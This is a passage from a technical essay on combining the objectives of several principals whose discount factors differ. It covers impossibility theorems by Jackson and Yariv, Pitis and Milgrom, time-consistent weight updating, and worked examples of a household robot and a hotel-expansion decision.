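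If Carol also has a factor of 0.9, the robot can average her tastes with Alice's and remain time-consistent, but not if it gives any influence to Bob, whose factor is different. A rule can also make someone a dictator without anyone intending it. When all treats have positive value, Bob's discounted total is always lower than Alice's, so a robot that maximizes the lower total obeys Bob. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) reports that Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed three rules for aggregating discount rates in 2018: maximizing the lowest total, a weighted sum, and a rule that uses the most pessimistic weights.

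The proof needs choices that spread consumption over at least three periods. With only two periods, or when each option is a single reward on a single date, the robot can use the average discount factor of 0.7 without overruling a preference that all its owners share.

The problem returns when the delivery date is uncertain. Option A delivers a treat tonight with probability 24%, two steps later with probability 50%, and otherwise so late that it is worth practically nothing. Option B delivers it at the next step with probability 70%, and otherwise just as late. Alice values A at 0.645 and B at 0.63, and Bob values them at 0.365 and 0.35, so both prefer A. The robot scores A at 0.485 and B at 0.49, so it ranks B higher. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves more generally that, for lotteries over dates, if the group's preference must take the form of expected discounted utility, only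 dictatorship always respects unanimous preferences.

Zuber had already shown that a planner can aggregate preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if everyone has the same discount factor. In his setting, each person has a separate stream, and any combination of streams is possible. Jackson and Yariv allow only streams that everyone shares, and their result is stronger because they derive a contradiction from fewer choices.

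They also note that their result resembles Mongin's theorem about conflicting beliefs. A discounted sum has the same form as an expected utility, with periods in place of states and discount factors in place of probabilities. In both theorems, the aggregate has to use a single set of discount factors or probabilities where the principals use several, though neither theorem follows from the other.

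### Voting

Instead of combining their utilities, Alice and Bob could vote on each pair of streams, with a third person to break ties. The person with the middle discount factor does not always decide the vote, so the group is not guaranteed to be as consistent as that person. Jackson and Yariv show this with an example of three voters whose factors are 0, ½ and 1. The extreme values keep the arithmetic simple.

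| Stream | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor ½ | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Y: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Z: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Y beats X with the votes of the least and most patient voters. Z beats Y with the votes of the least patient and middle voters, and X beats Z with the votes of the middle and most patient voters. These majorities form a cycle, so no stream beats both of the others. The least patient voter wants consumption at once and the most patient wants the highest total, while the middle voter also dislikes the dip in the second period. Because they disagree about three things rather than one, no voter holds a middle position on all of them.

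Cycles of this kind always exist under majority rule if at least three voters value each period's consumption alike and no majority shares a discount factor. The 2015 article extends this finding to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose for a group whose members differ in patience. According to their 2011 paper, 60 people at a University of California, Los Angeles laboratory each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. After every round, the computer paired the participants at random, and each received the payment that their partner's choice gave to one member of the group.

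The experimenters assigned each member a discount factor. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three successive periods and were worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 cents to a member with a factor of 0.9. In the main sessions, the planners saw the resulting payments instead of the tokens. In one pair of questions, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whatever the planner chose.

| Choice | Option | Payments to the three members | Total |
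|---|---|---|---|
| Now or next period | 105 now | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| | 160 next period | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| The same, one period later | 105 next period | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| | 160 the period after | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximizes the total chooses the earlier tokens in the first question and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the planners made this pair of choices. Over all the questions of this type, 75% of the 60 planners were present-biased, one was time-consistent, and the rest were future-biased or showed no clear pattern. About a third behaved as if they only added up the payments, while the rest also disliked inequality to varying degrees.

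The experiment deliberately involved no real delays, because they would have mixed the planners' own impatience with the group's. The results therefore show how people divide money between members with different assigned discount factors, and these choices look present-biased when we interpret the tokens as dates.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics of the theorem but object to what Jackson and Yariv conclude from it. In their view, the theorem's definition of time consistency conflates three different properties. The robot's three judgments about the treats worth 10 and 13 can illustrate these properties. Tonight, it compares 10 now with 13 at the next step, and 10 at step 3 with 13 at step 4. At step 3, it compares 10 now with 13 at the next step.

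- Stationarity means that tonight's two judgments agree. Delaying both treats by three steps makes no difference.
- Time invariance means that the robot chooses the same way at step 3 as it does tonight when the treats are equally far away.
- Time consistency means that tonight's plan for step 3 matches the choice it makes at step 3.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If the robot would take the 10 tonight and judges distant treats the same way (stationarity), it plans to take the 10 at step 3. If it also judges at step 3 as it does tonight (time invariance), it will take the 10 then, so its later choice matches its plan (time consistency).

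Having one property doesn't guarantee the others. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2013) describes someone who would rather have one apple on their 21st birthday than two the next day, but on any other date would wait a day for two. This person can make a plan and keep to it, so they are time-consistent, but their preferences are not stationary.

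Jackson and Yariv proved that a group's objective can't be stationary unless it gives weight only to people with the same discount factor. From this they concluded that it can't be time-consistent, but that step assumes time invariance. All three properties hold for one person who discounts exponentially, so Alice's and Bob's own choices don't show which property their robot should keep.

Millner and Heal show that the robot can be time-consistent if its weights change with the date. Suppose Alice's weight is w₁ tonight and Bob's is w₂. Tonight, the robot values any stream that begins at the next step at

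0.9w₁V₁ + 0.5w₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are what the stream will be worth to Alice and Bob when it begins. If the robot is to rank all such streams the same way at the next step, its weights then must be proportional to 0.9w₁ and 0.5w₂. So it has to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor at every step. Critch and Russell's theorem updates weights in a similar way, except that the multiplier there is the probability that each principal had given to the latest observation.

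If the weights are equal tonight, Alice's weight at step 3 is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or 0.85. The robot then scores the 13 at 13 × (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 10.9, which is more than 10, so it waits as planned.

| Robot's objective | Tonight: 10 now or 13 next step | Tonight: 10 at step 3 or 13 at step 4 | At step 3: 10 now or 13 next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at every date | 10 | 13 | 10 |
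| Equal weights tonight, updated at each step | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Alice's preferences only | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The first objective is time-invariant, the second is time-consistent, and only the third has all three properties.

We can also describe the second objective with fixed weights for Alice and Bob, if the robot counts each person's utility from the first evening, including evenings that have passed. The robot can't change the past, so only the future terms affect its choices, and these already include the extra discounting. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reaches a similar result for people who consume and save together, using a model in which the weights become part of the state that the planner has to track.

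### Evidence with real delays

Millner and Heal's distinction also changes what we can learn from laboratory experiments. The planners in Jackson and Yariv's experiment answered only the kind of question the robot answers tonight. None of them carried out a plan for one period and then chose again, so their choices are strong evidence against stationarity but reveal little about time consistency.

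Millner and Heal cite a 2014 analysis of household consumption over time by the economist Abi Adams and three colleagues. The data clearly rejected a model in which household members share one discount factor and have fixed weights. A model with different discount factors, and weights that change in the time-consistent way, fitted many households well. Adams and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that differences in discounting make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal draw the opposite conclusion.

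Denant-Boèmont and colleagues did repeat their questions at different dates, with 60 people in Rennes who attended three sessions, four weeks apart. The participants named the sum as good to them as €100 four weeks later, and in groups of five they named the sum as good as €500. Each group held four straw polls and then voted, and the median answer became the group's decision. Some participants, chosen at random, received the money they had decided on.

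On average, individuals violated all three properties in some of the tests, but the groups showed no significant violation of any of them. The researchers also simulated a planner who averaged the members' private answers, and this planner was inconsistent, as the individuals were.

This is consistent with Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because the groups mostly stopped discounting. Ten of the 12 groups (83%) treated money in four weeks as practically equal to money now, compared with 30% of individuals. For 78% of patient participants, more than four of the six group decisions matched their own preferences, while this was true of no impatient participant. So the groups were consistent because they followed their patient members, as the theorem would lead us to expect. There were only 12 groups, though, and students who commit to three sessions over eight weeks may be more patient than most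 people.

### What each choice costs

A stationary objective can count only Bob's preferences or only Alice's. Giving up one of the other two properties lets both count, but who is disadvantaged depends on which property is given up.

Suppose the robot divides its hour of work each evening between Alice's jobs and Bob's, and each person's utility for an evening is the logarithm of the minutes they get. A weighted sum of their utilities is then highest when each person's share of the hour equals their current weight. Bob is impatient, so they agree to start with weights of ⅚ for him and ⅙ for Alice.

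| Evening | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's minutes, time-consistent robot | 50 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 19 | under 1 |
| Bob's minutes, time-invariant robot | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On the first evening, both robots plan the first row, which Alice and Bob both prefer to half an hour each every evening. Bob gets his time early, and Alice gets more later in return for waiting. But the time-invariant robot goes back to the original weights every evening, so Alice gets ten minutes every night and never receives the extra time she was waiting for.

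The time-consistent robot keeps its promise to her, so from the tenth evening on, Bob gets less than a minute a night. He accepted this at the outset because he valued minutes ten evenings away about a thousandth as much as minutes that same night, but when the tenth evening comes, he values its minutes in full.

Millner and Heal defend time consistency with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would look only at the years ahead, take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, who would spend those too. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, and Millner and Heal suggest the reason is that we count what Ada has enjoyed since the inheritance.

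The inheritance gives the planner an obvious date from which to start counting. A time-consistent objective always needs a start date, and sometimes the choice is arbitrary. If Alice and Bob had bought the same robot a week later, it would treat them differently this evening, even though their preferences and their house would be the same.

Governments that use declining discount rates face the same choice. Suppose a government uses the 1% and 7% rates that the two economists recommended to judge a project that would cost $100 million in year 100 and return $120 million in year 110. Today, it values the return at about $108 million in year-100 money, so it plans to go ahead. If it restarts the schedule in year 100, the return is worth only about $84 million, and it cancels the project. It could avoid this by keeping today's schedule with its original dates, but people alive in year 100 would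 have to use a discount rate that today's government chose.

Millner and Heal think that time invariance often better describes what will happen in decisions like this. In their example, a nation finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Some care a lot about their descendants and others care little. Each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier generations have no vote. Millner and Heal offer this only as a prediction and leave open whether later generations ought to be bound by earlier decisions.

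## Why no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors

When a group keeps returning to the same weights, its choices depart from its plans. Pitis shows how harmful this can be with an example about procrastination, which we can apply to the household. Every day an agent either plays or works. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 towards Bob's objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 towards Alice's, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

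| Plan | Bob's total | Alice's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same problem, and if it recomputes the sum, the best plan is again to play that day and work later. An agent that recomputes every day therefore plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

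The agent still chooses play even if it knows that it will recompute the sum every morning. It has no memory, so what it does today can't affect what it does tomorrow. Its options therefore differ only in today's reward, which is higher for play.

This is clearly a loss for one person with two motives. When the objectives belong to Alice and Bob, it also transfers value from Alice to Bob, because Bob's favourite plan is to play for ever. Alice gets nothing, although the agent gave them equal weights.

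When the agent has only one state, no Markov reward can make "play once, then work" the best plan. Suppose that under some reward this plan beats "always work" by an amount D. Adding a day of play to the start of both plans turns them into "play twice, then work" and "play once, then work". Under a Markov reward, a shared first day multiplies the gap between two plans by that day's discount factor, γ, so playing twice beats playing once by γD. By the same argument, playing three times beats playing twice, and so on for every further day of play.

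In the table, the first day of play adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.02. The 0.20 is Bob's gain of 0.5 minus Alice's loss of 0.3. A day's delay multiplies his gain by 0.5 and her loss by 0.9, which leaves a gain of 0.25 and a loss of 0.27. No single discount factor can turn 0.20 into −0.02, because discount factors are never negative.

### The axioms

The example adds the objectives with equal weights. Pitis's theorem covers every way of combining them that satisfies a short list of axioms. The options are prospects (a starting state and a plan to follow from there) and lotteries over prospects.

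**Expected utility.** The principals and the aggregate all have expected-utility preferences, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

**Time consistency**, which Pitis calls dynamic consistency, requires that two plans beginning with the same action in the same state be ranked in the same order as what follows that action. This applies to both the principals' preferences and the aggregate preferences.

**Pareto indifference.** This is also Harsanyi's condition, applied to lotteries over prospects.

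**Technical conditions.** *Unrestricted domain* means that the method must work for any principals who satisfy the axioms, whatever their tastes and discount factors. *Sensitivity* means that each principal's preferences affect the aggregate, so nobody has a weight of zero.

None of these axioms mentions a reward or a discount factor. Both follow from expected utility and time consistency. Fix a state s and a first action a, and consider all the ways x in which the plan could continue. By time consistency, the value of the whole plan ranks the continuations in the same order as their own value at the next step. Both values average over lotteries, and two such scales with the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit. So there are two numbers, R(s, a) and γ(s, a), for which

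V(s, a then x) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × E[ V(next state, x) ]

This is the Bellman equation, the usual formula for the value of a plan in an MDP. R is a Markov reward and γ is a discount factor that may depend on the state and action. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had derived the same form from seven axioms. In that framework, γ may exceed 1 on some steps, provided that the agent discounts in the long run.

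By the theorem, no aggregate can satisfy all the axioms when principals may have different discount factors. An agent with a Markov reward on the given states would have a consistent expected-utility preference of the kind the axioms require, so any Markov reward that combines the principals' objectives must violate Pareto indifference or ignore a principal.

### The proof

The proof calculates one number in two ways. For some state and action, let Alice's discount factor be γ₁, Bob's γ₂ and the robot's γ. Take two continuations, x and y, either of which may be a lottery. Let D₁ be how much better x is than y for Alice at the next step, and let D₂ be the same for Bob.

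1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the robot's value is w₁ times Alice's plus w₂ times Bob's, plus a constant. By the Bellman equation, Alice's gap between "a then x" and "a then y" is γ₁D₁, because the reward for the shared first action cancels. Bob's gap is γ₂D₂. The robot's gap is therefore w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

2. Now apply the two results in the opposite order. By the robot's own Bellman equation, its gap is γ times its gap between x and y at the next step. By Harsanyi's theorem, that later gap is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. The robot's gap is therefore γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

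3. Both expressions describe the same gap, so

   w₁(γ₁ − γ)D₁ + w₂(γ₂ − γ)D₂ = 0

4. Choose x and y so that Alice is indifferent between them and Bob isn't. Then D₁ is 0 and D₂ is not. Since w₂ is not 0 either, γ₂ must equal γ.

5. Choose another pair so that Bob is indifferent and Alice isn't. By the same reasoning, γ₁ must equal γ. Alice and Bob therefore have the same discount factor.

Lotteries provide the pairs that steps 4 and 5 require. The three evenings are worth (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) to Alice and Bob. Suppose the robot has to finish a job first, which delays the evening by one step. Alice is indifferent between the compromise, worth (6, 6), and a lottery with a 60% chance of her own evening and a 40% chance of Bob's, since both are worth 6 to her. Bob values the compromise at 6 and the lottery at 4, a difference of 2. Before the job, that difference is only 1, because his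 discount factor is 0.5. If both principals have a weight of 1, the difference in value for the robot before the job must equal both 1 and 2γ, so its discount factor γ is 0.5.

If we swap the chances, Bob is indifferent and Alice prefers the compromise by 2. Judged before the job, she prefers it by 1.8, so γ must be 1.8/2 = 0.9. The robot can't use both this γ and the one the original chances required.

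The argument would fail if Alice's and Bob's values always rose and fell together, because no lottery could then change one without changing the other. The unrestricted domain condition avoids this problem by requiring the method to also work for people whose values don't move together.

The proof concerns a single state and a single action, so one mismatch in discount factors is enough to rule out a Markov aggregate. For example, Alice and Bob might both discount by 0.9 everywhere, except that when the robot drives Bob to the airport, he multiplies the value of everything that follows at home by 0.2.

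### Giving up a premise

A designer could accept a dictator. If Bob's weight is 0, the equation in step 3 holds with γ = 0.9, and the procrastinating agent always works. If Alice's weight is 0 instead, it always plays. More generally, the robot can combine any principals who share a discount factor and ignore the rest. The robot would then be consistent, but the designer would have little reason to describe it as working for the whole household.

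Imposing a common discount factor is more attractive, and much of reinforcement learning does so by definition. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), for instance, defines a problem with a list of costs and one discount factor for all of them. But a common discount factor changes Alice's and Bob's preferences, so the robot respects unanimity only under the changed preferences.

In the procrastination example, the right plan is to play once and then work, but no common discount factor produces it. With equal weights, play has a higher reward than work every day, so the agent always plays. If the designer raises the weight on work until work has the higher reward, the agent always works.

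In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) defend a single social rate by replacing the usual Pareto condition with one they call consensus Pareto. If everyone also counts equally and the social rate changes smoothly with individual rates, society selects its rate by a generalized median voter scheme, which takes the median of the members' rates and some numbers fixed in advance. If Alice's factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5 and the fixed number is 0.7, the group's factor is 0.7. If Bob's factor rose to 0.8, so would the group's. But a robot that uses 0.7 still rejects some changes that both Alice and Bob want, as with the three-step treats in the previous section.

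*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, gives each objective its own discount factor. It keeps the expected returns separate instead of merging them into one reward, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the designer also wants one consistent ranking of policies that trade one return against another.

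Giving up time consistency lets the designer keep every principal's weight positive and every discount factor unchanged, but it produces the procrastinating agent. The designer can't defend this outcome as a compromise, because the agent ends up carrying out the plan that is best under one objective, even though each day it calculates that a different plan is better.

Dropping expected utility for the aggregate would not remove the conflict, because Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't assume expected utility. Dropping it would still satisfy those who, like Diamond, doubt that it suits social choices.

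The remaining option, which Pitis chooses, is to let the aggregate's preferences depend on the past. In the procrastination example, the agent can carry out the best plan if it remembers whether it has already had its day of play. Its reward then depends on history, unless the state records that fact.

### Comparing different starting states

Pitis's axioms implicitly assume that preferences compare prospects that start in different states and ignore how the agent got there. The robot must rank "start in the kitchen and cook" against "start in the bedroom and clean", although at any moment it can choose only among plans that start where it is. Pareto indifference applies to these comparisons too, which is why Harsanyi's theorem gives the same weights in every state.

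A designer could give Alice and Bob one pair of weights in the kitchen and another in the bedroom. Time consistency then requires multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor at every step, up to a common scale, as in Millner and Heal's solution. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and the robot leaves the kitchen and returns three steps later. Alice's weight relative to Bob's must have grown by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8. But the robot is back in the same state, so its weights must be the same as before. With constant discount factors, one such loop is therefore enough to produce a contradiction.

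Refusing the comparison can help when discount factors vary by state. Suppose the robot alternates between the two rooms. Alice discounts the step out of the kitchen by 0.9 and the step out of the bedroom by 0.5, and Bob does the reverse, so each discounts a full round by 0.45. The robot can give Alice and Bob weights of 1 and 1 in the kitchen and 0.9 and 0.5 in the bedroom. When it gets back to the kitchen, the weights are equal again.

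This robot has a Markov reward, which is R₁ + R₂ in the kitchen and 0.9R₁ + 0.5R₂ in the bedroom. Its discount factor is 1 on leaving the kitchen and 0.45 on leaving the bedroom. Pitis's axioms exclude this reward only because they require the same weights in both rooms. But the case is contrived, and few households will have differences in patience that cancel out so exactly.

The requirement to ignore the past matters more. In a problem with one state, such as the procrastination example, it means the agent must rank future plans the same way every morning, which Millner and Heal call time invariance. Pitis's axioms therefore require time consistency explicitly and time invariance through the definition of a prospect. Millner and Heal's weighted sums can't combine these two properties.

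### From consumption streams to decision problems

Jackson and Yariv's theorem resembles Pitis's, but it concerns consumption streams that are known for certain, and its proof relies on trades across at least three periods. Pitis's options are lotteries over plans in an MDP. This lets Pitis use Harsanyi's theorem, which reduces the proof to a few lines of algebra. It also allows a weaker unanimity condition, Pareto indifference, but requires Pitis to assume that the aggregate maximizes expected utility.

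*The aggregation of preferences* (2011), the paper by Zuber that Jackson and Yariv compare with their own, had already covered both choice under uncertainty and deterministic streams. It shows that a stationary aggregate requires equal discount rates. It also shows that an aggregate that respects unanimity, does not depend on history and is time-consistent must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, which must themselves be additive over time. Pitis adds a derivation of the conflict from the components of a reinforcement learning problem and allows discount factors to vary from state to state.

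A more recent impossibility theorem is even closer to the robot's situation. *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) develops a result about environmental policy that Arrow described to Paul Milgrom. In its setting, clans with different discount factors share an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities. The theorem assumes only that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, which Milgrom calls "efficient". It doesn't require the aggregate to have a utility function or consistent preferences.

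Suppose that every action can lead to every state with positive probability, and that no two principals have the same discount factor. Then any efficient policy that depends only on the current state is one principal's favourite policy.

The proof begins, like Critch's, with the fact that any efficient policy must maximize a weighted sum of the principals' objectives. When outcomes are discounted back to the first day, each further day multiplies Bob's weight relative to Alice's by 0.5/0.9, so after ten days it is about 0.3% of what it was. A memoryless policy does the same thing in the same state on every day, so it must be optimal for the first day's weights and for those of every later day. In the limit, only the most patient person who started with a nonzero weight still has any influence.

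The procrastination example shows that a memoryless compromise can leave one principal worse off without helping the other. An agent that tosses a fair coin every morning to decide between play and work gives Bob an expected total of 0.5 and Alice 1.5. Playing once and then working also gives Bob 0.5, but it gives Alice 2.7.

That comparison also points to a gap in Milgrom's statement of the theorem, which defines a policy as a rule that depends only on the state. If the agent plays with probability q every day, Bob expects q and Alice expects 3(1 − q). Raising q helps Bob and hurts Alice, so a daily coin toss would count as efficient among these policies, although it is neither person's favourite. The proof works only if policies are also compared with plans that change over time. Allowing such plans is reasonable, since a household can easily agree to play today and work tomorrow.

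With that repair, the theorem gives a second argument about Markov rewards. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal memoryless policy, so in an environment like Milgrom's, every Markov reward has an optimal policy that is either one principal's favourite or inefficient. This holds even if the designer never meant the reward to be a weighted sum.

Milgrom explains that the theorem needs transitions with positive probability because otherwise the state could encode the date. If each day's states could lead only to a new set of states the next day, no state would recur, and an efficient policy could favour impatient people early and patient people later. Arrow believed that the date should be irrelevant to an environmental policy that begins today. A household robot's designer may not hold that principle, and can include the time in the state.

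## How much the agent must remember for one reward to work

An agent that knows the date can follow a plan to play today and work from tomorrow on. Pitis generalizes this by letting the weights on the principals' objectives depend on history, and proves that an aggregate can then satisfy all the axioms. After every step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor for the step. Millner and Heal's time-consistent planner updates its weights in the same way for consumption streams.

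The rule comes from the equation behind the impossibility. In that equation, w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ has to equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are the gaps between two continuations for Alice and Bob, and γ is the robot's own discount factor. If the robot may use new weights w₁′ and w₂′ at the next step, the second expression becomes γ(w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂). The two then agree for all continuations if

w₁′ = w₁γ₁/γ and w₂′ = w₂γ₂/γ

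Alice and Bob can therefore keep their different discount factors.

In the procrastination example, play counts towards Bob's objective with a factor of 0.5, and work counts towards Alice's with a factor of 0.9. Both weights start at 1, and the table uses γ = 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| Day | Bob's weight | Alice's weight | Score for play | Score for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
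| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 0.016 | 0.177 |

The agent gets the best total, 3.20, by playing on day 0 and working every day after that. If it recomputes its plan each morning, the plan stays the same.

An agent that remembered only whether it had already played would behave the same way here, but the weights also determine what the agent does when something unplanned happens. If a festival makes play worth 0.8 on day 1, play scores 0.4 and work scores 0.27, so the agent plays again. On day 5, play would have to be worth more than 5.67 for the agent to choose it.

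### One number per principal

Pitis adds one number per principal to the state instead of the whole history. This number is the product of γᵢ/γ over all steps so far, and multiplying it by the principal's starting weight gives the current weight. The combined reward then depends only on the enlarged state and the action.

If every discount factor is constant, the robot can work out all these numbers from the number of steps so far, so a step counter is enough however many principals there are.

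Counting days is not enough if the discount factors depend on what happens. In the earlier airport example, Alice and Bob both discount by 0.9, except that Bob discounts by 0.2 when the robot drives him to the airport. The robot therefore has to count airport trips instead. After one trip, Bob's weight is 0.22 times Alice's, and after two it is 0.05 times Alice's.

Pitis's theorem does not determine the robot's own discount factor γ. The table shows three ways to fix it in the procrastination example.

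| Rule for the robot's discount factor | Factor for the first step | Alice's and Bob's weights on day 1 | Rewards for work and play on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.27 and 0.25 |
| Same as the most patient principal's | 0.9 | 1 and 0.56 | 0.30 and 0.28 |
| Keeps the total weight constant | 0.7 | 1.29 and 0.71 | 0.39 and 0.36 |

Multiplying the rewards in the last column by the discount factor gives 0.27 and 0.25 in every row, so all three robots behave identically. The choice of rule matters only when someone compares values after different histories. Suppose Carol moves in on day 10 and the designer gives her a weight of 1. By then, Alice's and Bob's weights add up to 0.35 under the first rule, 1.00 under the second and 2 under the third, so Carol gets 74%, 50% or 33% of the total weight.

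Pitis calls the choice of γ a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. I agree, because an agent that never meets anyone like Carol would behave well under all three rules.

### The most patient principal gains weight

With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is multiplied by 1.8 at each step. If they start with equal weights, the ratio is about 19 after five steps, so Alice has 95% of the total weight.

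The ratio of the two discount factors determines how fast the weights shift. If Alice's factor is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.98, her weight grows by about 1% per step relative to his and takes about 290 steps to reach 19 times his. With more principals, the others all lose weight relative to the most patient one.

Bob's weight never reaches zero, so he still decides whenever Alice is indifferent. The robot also still does a job for him if he values it enough. After five steps, he must value it about 19 times as much as Alice values the alternative.

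### Combining patience and prediction

Alice and Bob may differ in their beliefs as well as their patience. Pitis leaves this case to future work, and Critch and Russell do not write out a rule for it, but their results combine in a few lines. From the first evening, the robot maximizes

w₁E₁[ Σₜ γ₁ᵗR₁ ] + w₂E₂[ Σₜ γ₂ᵗR₂ ]

where each principal's average uses that principal's beliefs. Now consider the robot's choice after a particular history of t steps. It can't change the rewards already earned or affect what happens after other histories. To Alice, the value of what follows this history counts in proportion to three things: her starting weight, the factor γ₁ᵗ by which she discounts anything that begins at step t, and the probability she gave to reaching this history. The same holds for Bob. As in Critch and Russell's theorem, the probabilities of the robot's own actions cancel. The robot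 therefore chooses whatever maximizes

w₁γ₁ᵗP₁(o | a) × E₁[V₁ | history, choice] + w₂γ₂ᵗP₂(o | a) × E₂[V₂ | history, choice]

where V₁ and V₂ are the discounted values from step t on. So after any history, the weight on principal i is proportional to

wᵢ × (accumulated discount) × (probability given to the observations)

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the formula reduces to Pitis's rule. If they have the same discount factor, it reduces to Critch and Russell's rule. If they share both, the weights are fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The formula also works when discount factors vary, as long as they depend only on what the robot observes and does. If Bob's factor depended on something hidden from the robot, such as whether he was asleep, the robot would have to estimate his accumulated discount too.

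At each step, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by their discount factor and by the probability they gave to the latest observation. Suppose Bob's discount factor is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9. If Bob gave 90% to a camera reading that then appears and Alice gave it 50%, both weights are multiplied by 0.45, because Bob's better prediction offsets his lower discount factor.

Bob would find it hard to keep this up, because he will sometimes be wrong. If he gives 90% to one of two possible readings and the other appears, the ratio of his weight to Alice's falls to a ninth. To stop that ratio from shrinking in the long run when Alice always says 50%, he would have to be right about 98% of the time and give his predictions that same probability.

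Smaller differences in patience are easier to offset. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.95. The true share of red cakes is 60%. Bob predicts 60% every evening, and Alice predicts 40%. If their weights start equal and 50 evenings produce 30 red cakes and 20 green ones, the ratios are as follows.

| What changes the weights | Bob's weight divided by Alice's |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | 58 |
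| Discounting only | 0.13 |
| Both | 7.3 |

Bob has 88% of the total weight, although he is less patient than Alice. His advantage lasts only if Alice never learns. If both learn, as Beker and Espino's investors do, the ratio of their probabilities settles, but discounting still reduces Bob's weight relative to Alice's by about 4% every evening, so she eventually has almost all the weight.

The robot also needs more memory in this case, because it must store each principal's current beliefs as well as the weights.

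### A hotel with two owners

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) start from an objective instead of axioms in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. Several principals share an MDP, each with their own reward and constant discount factor. The agent maximizes social welfare, defined as the sum of the principals' expected discounted total rewards. The sum can include any fixed starting weights, since a designer can multiply each principal's rewards by that principal's weight. Bahmani and colleagues study what kind of policy maximizes this sum and how hard it is to compute.

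In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If the agent expands it, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. The table gives their discounted totals in millions of dollars.

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
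| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand immediately and Bob would never expand, but the total is highest if the agent waits two years before expanding. Alice and Bob receive identical payments every year, so the agent needs memory only because the owners differ in patience.

Pitis's weights explain why the agent waits two years. When the agent decides, putting off the expansion for a year is worth 1.67 to Bob and −0.67 to Alice, so the agent should wait as long as Alice's weight is less than 2.5 times Bob's. The ratio of her weight to his starts at 1 and doubles every year, so it is 2 after one year and 4 after two, when the agent expands.

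If the agent has no memory and doesn't randomize, its best policy is never to expand, for a total of 13.5. It can do slightly better by tossing a weighted coin each year to decide whether to expand, until it does. Bahmani and colleagues report a total of 13.67 for such a policy. The paper gives the chance of not expanding each year as ¼, but the reported total matches a chance of ¾. The best weighting gives 13.68, about 3% less than the best policy with memory.

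In the procrastination example, the best memoryless policy is always to work. It gives 3.00 instead of 3.20, a loss of about 6%. These losses are small compared with that of the agent that keeps restarting its plan, which gets 1.00. In both examples, a designer who can't give the agent memory would do better to choose the best memoryless policy in advance than to let the agent recompute its plan.

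That policy can be hard to find, however. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known.

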